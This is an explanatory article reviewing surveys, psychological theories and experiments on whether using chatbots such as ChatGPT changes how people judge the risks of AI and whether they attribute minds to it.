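# Does using chatbots change how people judge AI risk and AI minds?

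## What the question means and how it is measured

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best known, ChatGPT, came out in November 2022. It and its rivals run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. Psychologists, political scientists and pollsters have since asked whether using a chatbot changes what people think about artificial intelligence (AI) in general. They have mostly studied how dangerous people think AI is and whether they think it has anything like a mind. These two judgements need not go together. For example, someone may think a chatbot has no mind and still expect AI to severely damage the labour market.

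AI has not clearly become less alarming to people as it has become more common. In February 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey. In another Pew survey that June, 52% said the spread of AI in daily life left them more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center, 2026). These figures describe the whole population, so they cannot show how using chatbots affects the people who use them. Suppose half of all adults start using chatbots, which lowers the share of worried people among them by ten points, while a year of bad news raises worry by five points among all adults. The national figure would not change, even though using chatbots had made people less worried. It could also stay the same if using chatbots made people more worried while something else reassured the public.

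### Use and users

Hands-on use is a person's own interaction with a chatbot or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision). Exposure is broader and covers any contact with a system's output, including output that somebody else asked for. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people had exposure without hands-on use: they rated ChatGPT's mental capacities before and after reading three short prompts with its responses. Hearing about AI is different from both. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video presenting LLMs as machines, tools or companions, or to watch nothing, and then asked what mental capacities LLMs have. Any effect of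 the video would come from a message about chatbots, and might differ from the effect of talking to one.

People use chatbots in several ways, and the most relevant here are work, search and companionship. Gottfried and colleagues found that 42% of American adults use chatbots to search for information and 4% for companionship, while 38% of employed adults use them at work. Users see a different side of the chatbot in each case. People who draft emails with a chatbot see how well it does a task they know. People who search with it mostly see factual claims, some of them wrong. People who want company may get warmth, jokes and talk of feelings.

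Experiments also differ in what they ask people to do. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had British adults improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge the persuasiveness of two opposing texts and answer questions about a difficult passage. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had people talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About half of the participants discussed personal and emotional subjects, and the rest discussed British policy. There is no good reason to assume that a result from the first setting holds in the second.

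Surveys usually measure use more crudely. Pew asks whether people "ever use" a chatbot, which groups occasional users with those who use one all day. Before 2026 it asked whether they had ever used one, so comparisons across years need some care. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked separately how often people used voice assistants such as Siri, companion apps such as Replika, and general chatbots, so companion-app users can be distinguished from people who use only general chatbots.

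The people studied also differ. Most studies concern lay users, who have no special training in AI. Developers build AI systems or software on top of them, and researchers study how the systems work and what they can do. Both groups tend to use AI far more than the public does, but they also have technical knowledge and a career in the field, so we cannot attribute their opinions to use alone. Expertise also doesn't guarantee scepticism about AI minds. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* describes the case of a Google engineer who announced in 2022 that LaMDA, an internal conversational system, was sentient, meaning roughly that it could have good and bad experiences. The engineer pointed to its apparent ability to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness. Google and the scientific community rejected the claim.

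### What counts as risk

Researchers who write about the "perceived risk" of AI may be measuring any of several things. The narrowest is fear of the chatbot itself, such as the fear that it will give false answers or that the company behind it will misuse what people type. Pew asked people who don't use chatbots whether this was because they distrusted the information or worried about their personal data. Someone can have both concerns without thinking that AI threatens jobs or human survival.

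Fear of losing one's own job to AI is a separate measure. Haslberger and colleagues asked how likely it was, over the next five years, that "My job will be replaced by an artificial intelligence, algorithm, computer software, or robot." They also asked about losing the job to a person with better technological skills. Pew asks a similar-sounding question about whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. A person's answers to the Haslberger and Pew questions can easily differ, since a nurse may expect millions of jobs to disappear but nursing to survive.

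Haslberger and colleagues measured perceived danger to humanity by asking people how far they agreed that "AI poses a serious threat to humanity". People answered on a five-point scale, which the researchers then reduced to two categories, agreeing and not agreeing. The statement doesn't specify a date, a type of disaster or a probability. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5% could answer differently because one thinks 5% is serious and the other thinks it is small.

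A risk estimate avoids that ambiguity by giving the probability of a specified harm. The best-known example is p(doom), which *P(doom) versus AI optimism* defines as the probability that AI will take over the world. The paper distinguishes that belief from the beliefs that AI is very bad and that AI will replace people. This is sensible because a person might detest AI-generated art, expect AI to do most office work within a decade and still put the chance of a takeover near zero. General attitudes such as worry and optimism mix these beliefs together. A probability is harder to give, and many people have never thought in such terms, but it can be compared with other people's probabilities and sometimes with what happens.

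What a study appears to find can depend on which questions it asks. In the British experiment, people who did their tasks with ChatGPT were on average no more or less likely than the others to expect to lose their jobs. But they were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to agree that AI threatens humanity or that government should limit some forms of it. Someone who saw only the job results would naturally conclude that using ChatGPT does not change fear of AI, while someone who saw only the result about humanity would conclude that it reassures people. Participants answered only once, after the tasks, so the experiment did not directly measure whether anyone changed their mind. Still, the most likely explanation is that some participants changed their views about the threat to humanity without changing their expectations about their own jobs.

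### Attributing a mind

Mind attribution is a person's judgement that a system has mental states. Opinion surveys cannot settle whether the system actually has them because, as *AI models as consciousness attributors* explains, the cues that influence people's judgement need not track the properties that would make a system conscious under a given theory. For example, a change of tone could make a chatbot seem more conscious without changing any of those properties.

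Psychologists usually divide mind attribution into agency, the capacity to think, plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. The division goes back to a 2007 study by Heather Gray and colleagues. Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception* reported that 2,399 people went online and compared pairs of characters, including a baby, a robot and God, on one of 18 mental capacities. The researchers looked at which capacities rose and fell together across the characters and found two clusters: experience, which included hunger, fear, pain, pride and joy, and agency, which included self-control, memory, planning and thought.

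Ladak and colleagues used a short version of this scale with 975 Americans. They measured agency by asking how far an entity can make plans and work towards goals, and how far it can exercise self-control. They measured experience by asking about physical or emotional pain and pleasure. Participants rated ChatGPT about the same as a rock on experience, and between a rock and an ant on agency.

Studies disagree about how much agency people attribute to ChatGPT. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, found that 529 people rated ChatGPT below adults but above infants, animals and robots on a factor called Thinking. Colombatto and colleagues asked 410 Americans about ChatGPT's memory, knowledge, communication and reasoning, among other things, and the average rating was 59 on a scale from 1 to 100. Differences in wording probably explain much of the disagreement. A chatbot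 displays knowledge and fluent language in every reply, whereas people more readily see self-control and the pursuit of goals in an animal. Agency scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the items match. The low scores for experience are more consistent across studies. Colombatto's participants gave an average of 12 for states such as fear, happiness and guilt, and Stone's rated ChatGPT below everything except robots.

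Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022) dispute that there are two dimensions. In *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, they report four studies in which each participant judged a wide range of humans, animals and other things, and conclude that a single dimension describes the judgements best. That may be true across the whole range, where humans score high on everything and rocks score low. But a single score would be a poor measure for chatbots. The average of 59 and 12 would describe neither judgement, and an average would not show whether use had made people think a chatbot cleverer but no more capable of feeling.

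Seeming conscious also has to be distinguished from being conscious. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how conscious or sentient AI assistants "seem to you" during an interaction, and then whether such assistants are "actually conscious or sentient in a fundamental sense". Answers to the first question correlated only weakly, at 0.28 to 0.30, with answers to the second and to related items on emotions, self-awareness, pain and pleasure. At that level, less than a tenth of the variation in one answer goes with variation in the other. Many people evidently get a strong impression of consciousness but discount it.

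Everyday speech is a poor guide for the same reason. People who say their chatbot is sulking may be joking or playing along, although *Three frameworks for AI mentality* argues that a significant number of users may really mean it. Even answers to a direct question can be interpreted in different ways. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants to rate ChatGPT from 1 (clearly has no conscious experiences) to 100 (clearly has them). About 57% chose a number above 1, which the researchers took as attributing some possibility of consciousness, but the median was 6. It would be fair to report that most people think ChatGPT might be conscious, or that most think it almost certainly is not, so readers need to know the scale to interpret such surveys.

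### What each kind of study can show

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who uses the chatbot, so the two groups should on average have similar ages, temperaments and earlier opinions. A difference in their answers afterwards is therefore good evidence that using the chatbot caused it. Haslberger and colleagues randomly assigned 504 people to do their tasks with ChatGPT and 537 to do them without it. Everyone already had a ChatGPT account, although 23% said they never used it, and the median participant finished the whole survey in about 28 minutes. The experiment therefore measures only the effect of one more short session on people who had been curious enough to sign up.

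Kirk and colleagues' trial makes a different comparison, because all the participants talked to a model. The researchers randomly assigned how strongly the model sought a relationship with participants, what they talked about and whether it remembered earlier conversations. The results show how the effects of one style of chatbot compare with those of another, but not what happens when someone who hasn't used chatbots starts using them. The researchers also compared 2,028 people in the month-long study with 1,506 who had a single conversation. They did not randomly assign people to the two studies, and they label this comparison non-causal.

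A panel questions the same people more than once. In Denmark, 5,899 adults gave their views before ChatGPT's release and again two years later, when they also reported whether they had used it. *ChatGPT Use Reduces Uncertainty on Healthcare AI* reports that views grew more cautious overall, but that among people who were undecided at first, those who had used ChatGPT were more likely to end up seeing more benefits than risks. Following individuals shows whose views changed, so people who were enthusiastic all along are not mistaken for people who were won over by using ChatGPT. But it cannot rule out that some people were already warming to AI and tried ChatGPT for that reason.

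A single survey records what people think at one time and which opinions go with which habits. Repeating it shows how opinions change. The survey behind *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) is unusual in asking about both the mental faculties of AI and the threat of AI doing harm. It ran once in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and twice in 2023, after it. Repeated surveys can show when opinion changed, but not whether chatbots caused the change, because much else happened between 2021 and 2023.

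The main problem with surveys is selection, because people who choose to use AI already differ from those who do not. Among the American non-users whom Gottfried and colleagues questioned, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using AI, 54% gave concern about their personal information and 45% gave distrust of the answers. A survey would therefore tend to find users friendlier to AI than non-users even if chatbots had never changed anyone's mind. Selection can also work the other way, when people take up chatbots because they are afraid of being left behind at work. Analysts can adjust for age, education and anything else the questionnaire recorded, but not for a disposition that nobody measured. The problem is worst for developers and researchers, because people who expected AI to be disastrous, or to achieve little, may have chosen other careers.

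## What psychological theory predicts

A difference between users and non-users is easier to interpret if a theory predicted its direction in advance. Several theories make predictions about chatbots, although psychologists developed most of them by studying other things, such as nuclear power, gambles and household gadgets. These predictions conflict. Some imply that using chatbots will make AI seem safer, while ordinary reasoning from evidence implies that people should worry more if a chatbot turns out to be smarter than they expected. Most of the theories cover either risk or minds, but not both.

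### Familiarity and liking

The mere-exposure effect is the tendency to like something more after repeated contact with it, even without learning anything new about it. *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1968) opens with a news story about a student who attended a class in Oregon inside a big black bag, with only bare feet showing. According to the professor, the other students were hostile at first, then curious and finally friendly.

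Zajonc tested the idea on things that meant nothing to the participants. In the first experiment, 72 people looked at and pronounced made-up "Turkish" words. Each word appeared up to 25 times, for about two seconds at a time, and which words appeared often varied from person to person. Participants then guessed whether each word meant something good or bad. All 12 words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them twice or less. Because the words might simply have become easier to pronounce, Zajonc repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that people only looked at, and found the effect for all but one. He also found it for nine of 12 photographs of men's faces.

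The ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to ten raised them about as much as going from ten to 100. This could explain why other researchers found no effect with ordinary English words, which people have already seen thousands of times. If exposure to chatbots works the same way, a short laboratory session should have the largest effect on people who have never used one and almost no effect on people who use one every day.

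The effect also has limits. Zajonc thought that people and animals are wary of anything new and relax when no harm follows, so the prediction fails if the chatbot does something unpleasant. Liking may also decline with continued use, since a later meta-analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles found that it typically rises with repetition and then falls, at least for things people see. Experiments with nonsense words can't establish how many conversations it would take for people to tire of a chatbot.

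The mere-exposure effect is hard to apply to chatbots mainly because people who use one also learn what it can do, so any change in their opinions may come from what they learned rather than from exposure alone. The effect is also about liking, and doesn't directly concern danger or minds. To predict a change in perceived risk, we need a second theory that connects liking with risk.

### Feelings and perceived risk

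"Affect" means a good or bad feeling, and a heuristic is a mental shortcut. According to the theory of the affect heuristic, people judge how risky a technology is by their overall feeling about it, which is quicker than weighing the evidence. They judge its benefits by the same feeling, so people who like a technology think it both safe and useful, and people who dislike it think it neither. Yet if anything, we would expect riskier technologies to be more useful, because societies tend to ban dangerous technologies unless they are useful.

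Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested this in two experiments. In the first, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including bicycles, pesticides and explosives. About half the students had only about five seconds for each rating, which left little time to reason. The average correlation between an item's rated risk and rated benefit was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. This is what we would expect if people rely more on feelings when short of time.

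The second experiment is more relevant to chatbots because the researchers tried to change people's opinions. Students in Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text on either the risks or the benefits of each, and then rated them again. After a text about nuclear power's good safety record, the average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and the average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not discuss benefits. But when a text changed the intended judgement, the other judgement moved in the predicted direction only 45% of the time, and in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

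*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about high benefits lowered the risk rating by 0.62 points on average, and reading about low risks raised the benefit rating by 0.74. But reading about low benefits did not raise the risk rating. The researchers point out that neither they nor Finucane and colleagues showed that feelings cause the link between the two ratings. Some participants may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

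If the same pattern holds for chatbots, perceived AI risk should fall among people who find one useful but not rise among those who find one useless. Use would then reduce fear on average even if half of users were disappointed. The reassurance could also spread to harms unrelated to the user's experience. Someone who likes a chatbot because it writes good cover letters might worry less about AI-designed weapons. These predictions assume that using a product affects perceived risk in the same way as reading a paragraph about one, which neither experiment tested.

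Some technologies frighten people much more than their death toll would suggest. *Perception of risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, attributes this to two dimensions found in people's ratings of many hazards on many characteristics. Dread risk covers characteristics such as lack of control, catastrophic potential and fatal consequences. Unknown risk is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. Nuclear reactor accidents score high on both dimensions and bicycles low on both. The public's overall sense of risk follows dread most closely, whereas experts' judgements follow expected annual deaths.

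Hands-on use should make AI less unknown, since users see what it does and often notice its mistakes at once. It is less clear why use should reduce dread, since drafting emails with a chatbot doesn't give people more control over the companies that build AI or make a catastrophe less deadly. Because dread affects the public's view of risk more than unfamiliarity does, people could find AI much less mysterious and still be nearly as afraid of it. AI agents might even increase dread if people watch one do something they didn't ask for and couldn't stop.

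### Rare failures

People seem to act differently depending on whether they learn about a risk by reading the odds or by living with it. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap. ("Experience" here means what has happened to a person, not the capacity to feel.) Parents who look up a childhood vaccine may read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after it. A doctor knows the same figure but has vaccinated many children and probably never seen a seizure, so the doctor may worry less.

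*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two ways of learning among 100 students in Israel. Half read descriptions of pairs of gambles, such as an 80% chance of 4 points (and otherwise nothing) against 3 points for certain. The other half could press two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked to see the payoffs before choosing one for real money. For this pair, 36% of those who read the description chose the risky option, compared with 88% of those who pressed the buttons. Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average. The students who learned by sampling chose as if rare outcomes mattered less than their probability warranted.

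One reason is that the students did not sample much. The median was 15 presses per problem, and 78% of the time a student saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In one problem, 18 of 25 students never saw it at all. Recent outcomes also counted for more, and a rare event is unlikely to have happened recently. The second half of a student's samples predicted the final choice 75% of the time, and the first half only 59%.

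Researchers have argued about how much of this gap is psychological and how much comes from the samples people see. Fox and Hadar suggested that sampling error explains the gap, according to Barron and Ursino (2013) in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. On this view, people respond sensibly to what they have seen, but most of them have seen too few rare events. Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, in *The reversed description-experience gap*, found that the gap reverses after controlling for biases in the samples.

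The largest review, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig), analysed more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points, much smaller than in the original experiment. It was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, and on the same measure it nearly vanished when both options were risky. The largest cause was that people drew small samples, but some of the gap remained even with almost no sampling error.

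People can use a chatbot many times without seeing a rare failure. Suppose a chatbot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing badly on each use, independent of other uses. After 1,000 uses, about 90% of people will not have seen a bad failure (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). After 10,000 uses, about 37% still will not have seen one.

If a chatbot fails in one of every 10,000 uses, about 90% of people who use it 1,000 times will never see the failure. They would be wrong to conclude that it doesn't happen, because even if the rate were 30 times higher, about 5% of users would still see no failures. The roughly 10% who do see a failure will experience a rate of at least one in 1,000, which is at least ten times the true rate. Use should therefore make most people too relaxed about such failures and a few people too alarmed. A study that reports only the average could miss this, because the two errors offset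 each other.

Warnings may not correct the majority for long. In one demonstration, experimenters told people the odds and then let them choose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and taking a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. People tended to prefer the certain loss at first, but to switch to the gamble within five rounds of seeing the results. Similarly, someone who has read that chatbots invent facts might stop checking the answers after a few turn out to be correct.

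The prediction is different for catastrophes that would affect a whole society. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) extends the distinction beyond gambles to risks such as pandemics and cyberwarfare. But chatbot users have no more experience of a global AI catastrophe than non-users do. Neither group has seen one, and both would know if one happened. Such a catastrophe might also depend on systems that nobody has built yet. So even a thousand trouble-free conversations are hardly any reason to lower an estimate of that risk. Users may lower it anyway, if they treat the safety of their own chatbot as evidence about AI in general.

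The experiments also measured choices between gambles, and people can know how likely a rare event is yet choose as if it hardly mattered. So evidence that heavy users take more risks with a chatbot would not show that they estimate the risks to be lower.

### Why people see minds in machines

None of these theories predicts whether using a chatbot will make people attribute more of a mind to it. The best-known theory that does comes from Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, in *On Seeing Human* (2007). They define anthropomorphism as attributing humanlike characteristics, motives, intentions or emotions to non-human agents, and explain it with three factors.

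The first factor is elicited agent knowledge. People usually know much more about being human than about being a bat or a computer, so they start from what they know about themselves and other people. They then correct this first impression if they have better information about the agent and make the effort to use it. Someone who knows that a language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it can explain the sentence "I'm so sorry to hear that" without assuming that the model feels sorry. People who know more about how an agent works should therefore be less likely to attribute a mind to it.

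Effectance motivation is the desire to understand and predict one's surroundings. Treating a thing as if it had intentions is a convenient way to predict it, so people should do this more when it behaves erratically or when they badly need to know what it will do next. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz et al., 2010) supports this. People whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say the computer had a mind of its own, and people saw more of a mind in gadgets that the experimenters described as unpredictable.

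The last factor, sociality motivation, is the need for company. People who lack human company may make up for it by seeing human qualities in an animal or a device. In *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction* (2008), Epley and colleagues found that lonelier people described gadgets, including an alarm clock that rolls away from its owner, in more human terms. That result is a correlation, but the paper also reports experiments in which participants who were made to feel lonely described their pets in more human terms or believed more strongly in supernatural beings.

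Using chatbots does not necessarily lower mind attribution, even though users know more about chatbots than non-users do. The theory concerns knowledge of how the agent differs from a human, and conversation may not provide much of that. Users mostly see fluent and often sympathetic replies, which make people think of human minds. Use should lower mind attribution when it reveals something about how the chatbot works, for instance when the same question gets two contradictory answers. But contradictory answers also make a chatbot harder to predict, and the need to predict it should raise mind attribution.

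The effect of social need over time is also hard to predict. A lonely person should at first be more ready to see a mind in a chatbot. If talking to it relieves the loneliness, the motive weakens, and the person might attribute less mind to it. If the person comes to depend on it for company, they might attribute more. The theory does not predict which will happen, and it does not treat agency and experience separately. A reasonable guess is that the desire to predict a chatbot mainly affects judgements of agency, because attributing plans and intentions to it helps with prediction. Loneliness may mainly affect judgements of experience, because people want a companion who feels something.

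### Learning what a model can do

The simplest possibility is that people learn from what they see. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will soon be able to do most office work, a 10% chance of a serious economic crisis if it can, and a 1% chance of one if it can't. Their overall estimate of the risk of a crisis is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.8%.

Now the person tries a frontier model, one of the most capable available at the time, and it writes a difficult report well. Say the chance of such a good result is 80% if AI is close to doing most office work and 20% if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the person's probability that AI is that close rises from 20% to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16), or 50%. Their risk estimate rises to 5.5%. The person may be delighted with the report and still have good reason to worry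 more. If the model writes the report badly, the same reasoning lowers the estimate.

Average worry should rise only if people had underestimated what AI can do before they tried it. With the numbers above, the model does well 32% of the time and badly 68% of the time. Weighted by those chances, the two revised estimates, 5.5% and about 1.5%, average exactly the original 2.8%. This holds for any consistent set of beliefs, because someone who expects to be more worried tomorrow should already be more worried today. The prediction therefore depends on which model people use and what they expected of it.

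Slovic also argued that a train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the families affected, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause great alarm, because people take it as a sign of worse to come. People could take an unexpectedly clever answer from a chatbot as the same kind of sign.

Learning may also affect mind attribution. Seeing a model make a sensible plan gives people reason to attribute more agency to it if they think making such a plan requires a mind, but not if they think planning is just computation.

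### Where the predictions conflict

The affect heuristic and plain learning conflict most directly. When someone discovers that a chatbot can do a day's work in a few minutes, the affect heuristic predicts that they will like AI more and fear it less, while plain learning predicts that they will fear it more. If both effects occur, the average change could be close to zero, and researchers might wrongly conclude that use has no effect.

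An experiment could separate the effect of liking a chatbot from the effect of learning what it can do by giving each person a strong or weak model with a warm or curt manner. If liking drives perceived risk, people with warm models should worry less, whether the model is strong or weak. If learning drives it, people with strong models should worry more, provided they had expected a weaker one. The experimenters would also have to ask how much people like the model and how capable they think it is, since people may like a model more simply because it is capable.

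When people judge whether a chatbot has a mind, the main conflict is between their knowledge of how it works and their need for social connection. Experimenters could test this by measuring everyone's loneliness, then giving some people an explanation of how the model works and others only a friendly conversation with it.

| Mechanism | Perceived risk after use | Mind attribution after use | Result that would single it out |
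|---|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Falls if liking lowers perceived risk; the fall may reverse after very heavy use | No prediction | Repeated contact that teaches people nothing still lowers perceived risk |
| Affect heuristic | Falls after good experiences, even for unrelated harms; changes little after disappointing ones | No prediction | A warmer manner lowers perceived risk although people think the model no more capable |
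| Dread and unknown risk | Falls a little as AI becomes familiar; dread remains | No prediction | People find AI less mysterious but no less catastrophic |
| Description-experience gap | Falls for rare everyday failures in most users and rises in the few who meet one; no good reason to change for catastrophe | No prediction | Perceived risk depends on whether a person has met a failure, however much they like the chatbot |
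| Knowledge of the agent | No prediction | Falls if use reveals how the model differs from a human | An explanation of the model lowers mind attribution more than conversation does |
| Desire to predict the agent | No prediction | Rises if the model seems erratic; falls as it becomes predictable | Erratic replies raise mind attribution, especially agency |
| Social need | No prediction | Starts higher in lonely people; may rise or fall as they get company | The same conversation raises mind attribution most in lonely people |
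| Plain learning | Rises if the model exceeds expectations; falls if it disappoints | Rises only in people who think the ability requires a mind | A stronger model raises perceived risk even among people who enjoy using it |

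## Experiments on use and the perceived risk of AI

Very few experiments have randomly assigned some people to use a chatbot and then asked everyone about the risks of AI. Researchers ran the main ones in the spring and summer of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, when most people had never tried it. The results suggest that a short session with a chatbot makes people somewhat less afraid of AI, but which fears it affects differs between experiments.

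### Working with ChatGPT

The British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues is the largest. In the spring of 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 34,211 people about ChatGPT, and only 5,350 had their own account. Of these, 1,041 took part in the experiment that July. About two-thirds were men, and nearly 80% had a degree.

The email participants had to improve was rude and full of spelling mistakes. The two opposing texts were about universal basic income, and the difficult passage came from a practice test for law school applicants. YouGov paid double its usual rate and gave a bonus to the best tenth of each group, so people had a reason to try hard. Most of those who used ChatGPT probably used GPT-3.5, because free accounts had no access to the stronger GPT-4 and only 16% of the account holders YouGov found paid for a subscription.

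The researchers expected the experience to worry people. Before collecting any data, they registered the predictions that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid of losing their jobs and more negative about AI. Neither prediction came true. Their 2024 preprint gives these figures:

| Statement | Share without ChatGPT who agreed or thought it likely | Difference among those told to use ChatGPT |
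|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | −10.2 points |
| The government should limit the use of some forms of AI | 66.6% | −8.3 points |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | +8.8 points |
| Products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | +7.5 points |
| My job will be replaced by AI, software or a robot | 19.1% | −2.7 points (not significant) |
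| I will lose my job because others are better with technology | 9.2% | +0.2 points (not significant) |

The preprint's main text gives slightly different ranges, including 5 to 8 points for the two questions on benefits. Haslberger and colleagues published the study in the *Journal of European Public Policy* in 2025 and again reported that use did not make people more worried about their own jobs.

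The fall in the perceived threat to humanity is unlikely to be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 16 points, and it would remain significant if the usual 5% threshold were divided by ten to account for the ten questions on jobs, AI, social policy and political orientation. The fall was similar for men (10 points) and women (11 points). It was larger among graduates (12 points) than among others (7 points), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

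The results on jobs are less clear. The interval for being replaced by AI runs from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of 2, so the experiment rules out a large increase in that fear but not a moderate decrease. For losing out to people with better skills, the results differed between groups. The share of women who thought this likely was 13% without ChatGPT and 7% with it, compared with 8% and 10% among men, and 6% and 14% among people without a degree. Perhaps some of those without a degree saw how much ChatGPT could do and worried that others would make better use of it. But only 213 people in the experiment had no degree, and comparing enough subgroups will usually produce a few differences by chance.

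People who used ChatGPT were also more supportive of government-funded training, by 0.21 points on a five-point scale, and placed themselves slightly further left politically. Support for guaranteed jobs and unemployment benefits rose less, and those increases were only marginally significant. Haslberger and colleagues think that users expected to benefit from AI themselves but were concerned about other people. That is possible, but participants weren't asked whether they expected other people to lose their jobs. Greater worry about other workers also doesn't fit well with the open-ended answers about AI and the labour market, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote slightly less about coping with job losses and slightly more about what AI can't do.

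Those written answers are also relevant to why ChatGPT reassured people. The vast majority of users rated it useful or very useful, so the affect heuristic could explain the result. But if using ChatGPT also drew their attention to its limits, some of them may have learned that AI was less powerful than they had feared. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show whether a better model would probably reassure people more because it is more useful, or might frighten them because it is less limited.

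### Short conversations

*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from April 2023 with 220 participants, many fewer than in the British experiment. It compared people who had a short conversation with a GPT-3.5 chatbot to people who did not. The conversation made people fear the chatbot less and enjoy it more, but also made them more critical and realistic about what it could do.

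Talking with the chatbot reassured people about it and also made them less afraid of AI in familiar, concrete uses such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones. Their hopes for what AI could do for society did not change. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that a conversation can change how people feel about a chatbot without changing their view of AI in general.

That fits the prediction that using a chatbot makes AI less mysterious but does little to reduce dread. Participants' reduced fear and lower opinion of the chatbot's abilities would also make sense if they had overestimated it beforehand. Enjoyment could have reduced fear too, as the affect heuristic predicts, so this experiment has the same ambiguity as the British one.

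By contrast, *AI and the Future of Politics*, a master's thesis (Manschein, 2023), reports that both using a chatbot and watching a video about the technology were associated with more fear of job loss in a German experiment. In May and June 2023, 199 people used a GPT-3.5 chatbot for three minutes, 226 others watched a two-minute video about how the technology could change various professions, and 327 did neither. Participants then rated how likely they were to lose their job in the next five to ten years.

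Most of the evidence for this is indirect. Manschein's thesis is mainly about populism, and its clearest result is that 62% to 64% of those who had chatted or watched the video agreed that the will of the people should be the most important principle in politics, compared with 52% of the others. Manschein estimated that fear of losing one's job accounted for about 3 of the 12 percentage points by which the chatbot raised agreement. This estimate was significant only at the looser 10% level, and Manschein warns that it is quite uncertain.

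The comparison group may explain why the German and British results differ. Manschein did not mention AI to the comparison group before asking about their jobs, whereas the chat and video groups had just thought about AI and written down their feelings about it. Any difference could therefore come from being reminded of AI rather than from using it, and the similar results for the video make that more likely. In Britain, both groups knew that the study was about generative AI, so that experiment is better evidence about the effect of use. The German experiment may show the effect of a chatbot bringing AI to mind for people who weren't thinking about it.

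The German groups also ended up very different sizes. If more people dropped out of the chat group, or Manschein excluded more of its members for poor answers, those who remained may have differed from the comparison group in ways that affected their answers.

### Longer use and general attitudes

A longer session does not necessarily have a larger effect. Keung and So (2025), in *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, had 110 people in Hong Kong talk in Cantonese to a GPT-4 chatbot for about 50 minutes about something that was troubling them. The researchers told half of them that they were talking to a human counsellor and revealed the truth afterwards. Everyone filled in a questionnaire on general attitudes to AI before and after the session, usually within hours. It had 12 positive statements about AI and eight negative ones, for example on whether AI is dangerous or unethical.

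Attitudes hardly changed. Among those who knew they were talking to AI, the average for the positive statements went from 3.50 to 3.48 on a five-point scale. The average for the negative statements, scored so that higher numbers mean a more favourable view, went from 3.00 to 3.09. Neither change was statistically significant. Among those who had thought they were talking to a human, the positive average rose from 3.46 to 3.58, which was not quite significant, and the negative average barely changed.

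Keung and So had predicted this, on the theory that people interpret new experiences to fit what they already believe. Their other results are some evidence for that theory. People who knew the counsellor was AI rated its support at 6.34 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.12 from those who thought it was human. When the second group learned it was AI, their average rating of the same conversation fell to 6.61. So people's opinions of AI affected how they judged the chatbot, but using it had little visible effect on those opinions.

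However, these results don't rule out an effect of the session on attitudes. Everybody talked to the chatbot, so there is no comparison group of non-users. For the negative statements, the 95% confidence interval among those who knew the chatbot was AI runs from a fall of 0.04 points to a rise of 0.21. A rise of 0.21 would be large, because the standard deviation of people's initial scores (a measure of how much they varied) was only 0.45. The study also left out 27 people who had chatted for less than 40 minutes. If some of them stopped because they disliked the chatbot, excluding them would make the results look too favourable.

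Participants also may not have found the session very good. Their stress about the problem fell by between half a point and one point out of ten, but they rated the chatbot's helpfulness at about the middle of the scale. The affect heuristic therefore gives little reason to expect perceived risk to fall here.

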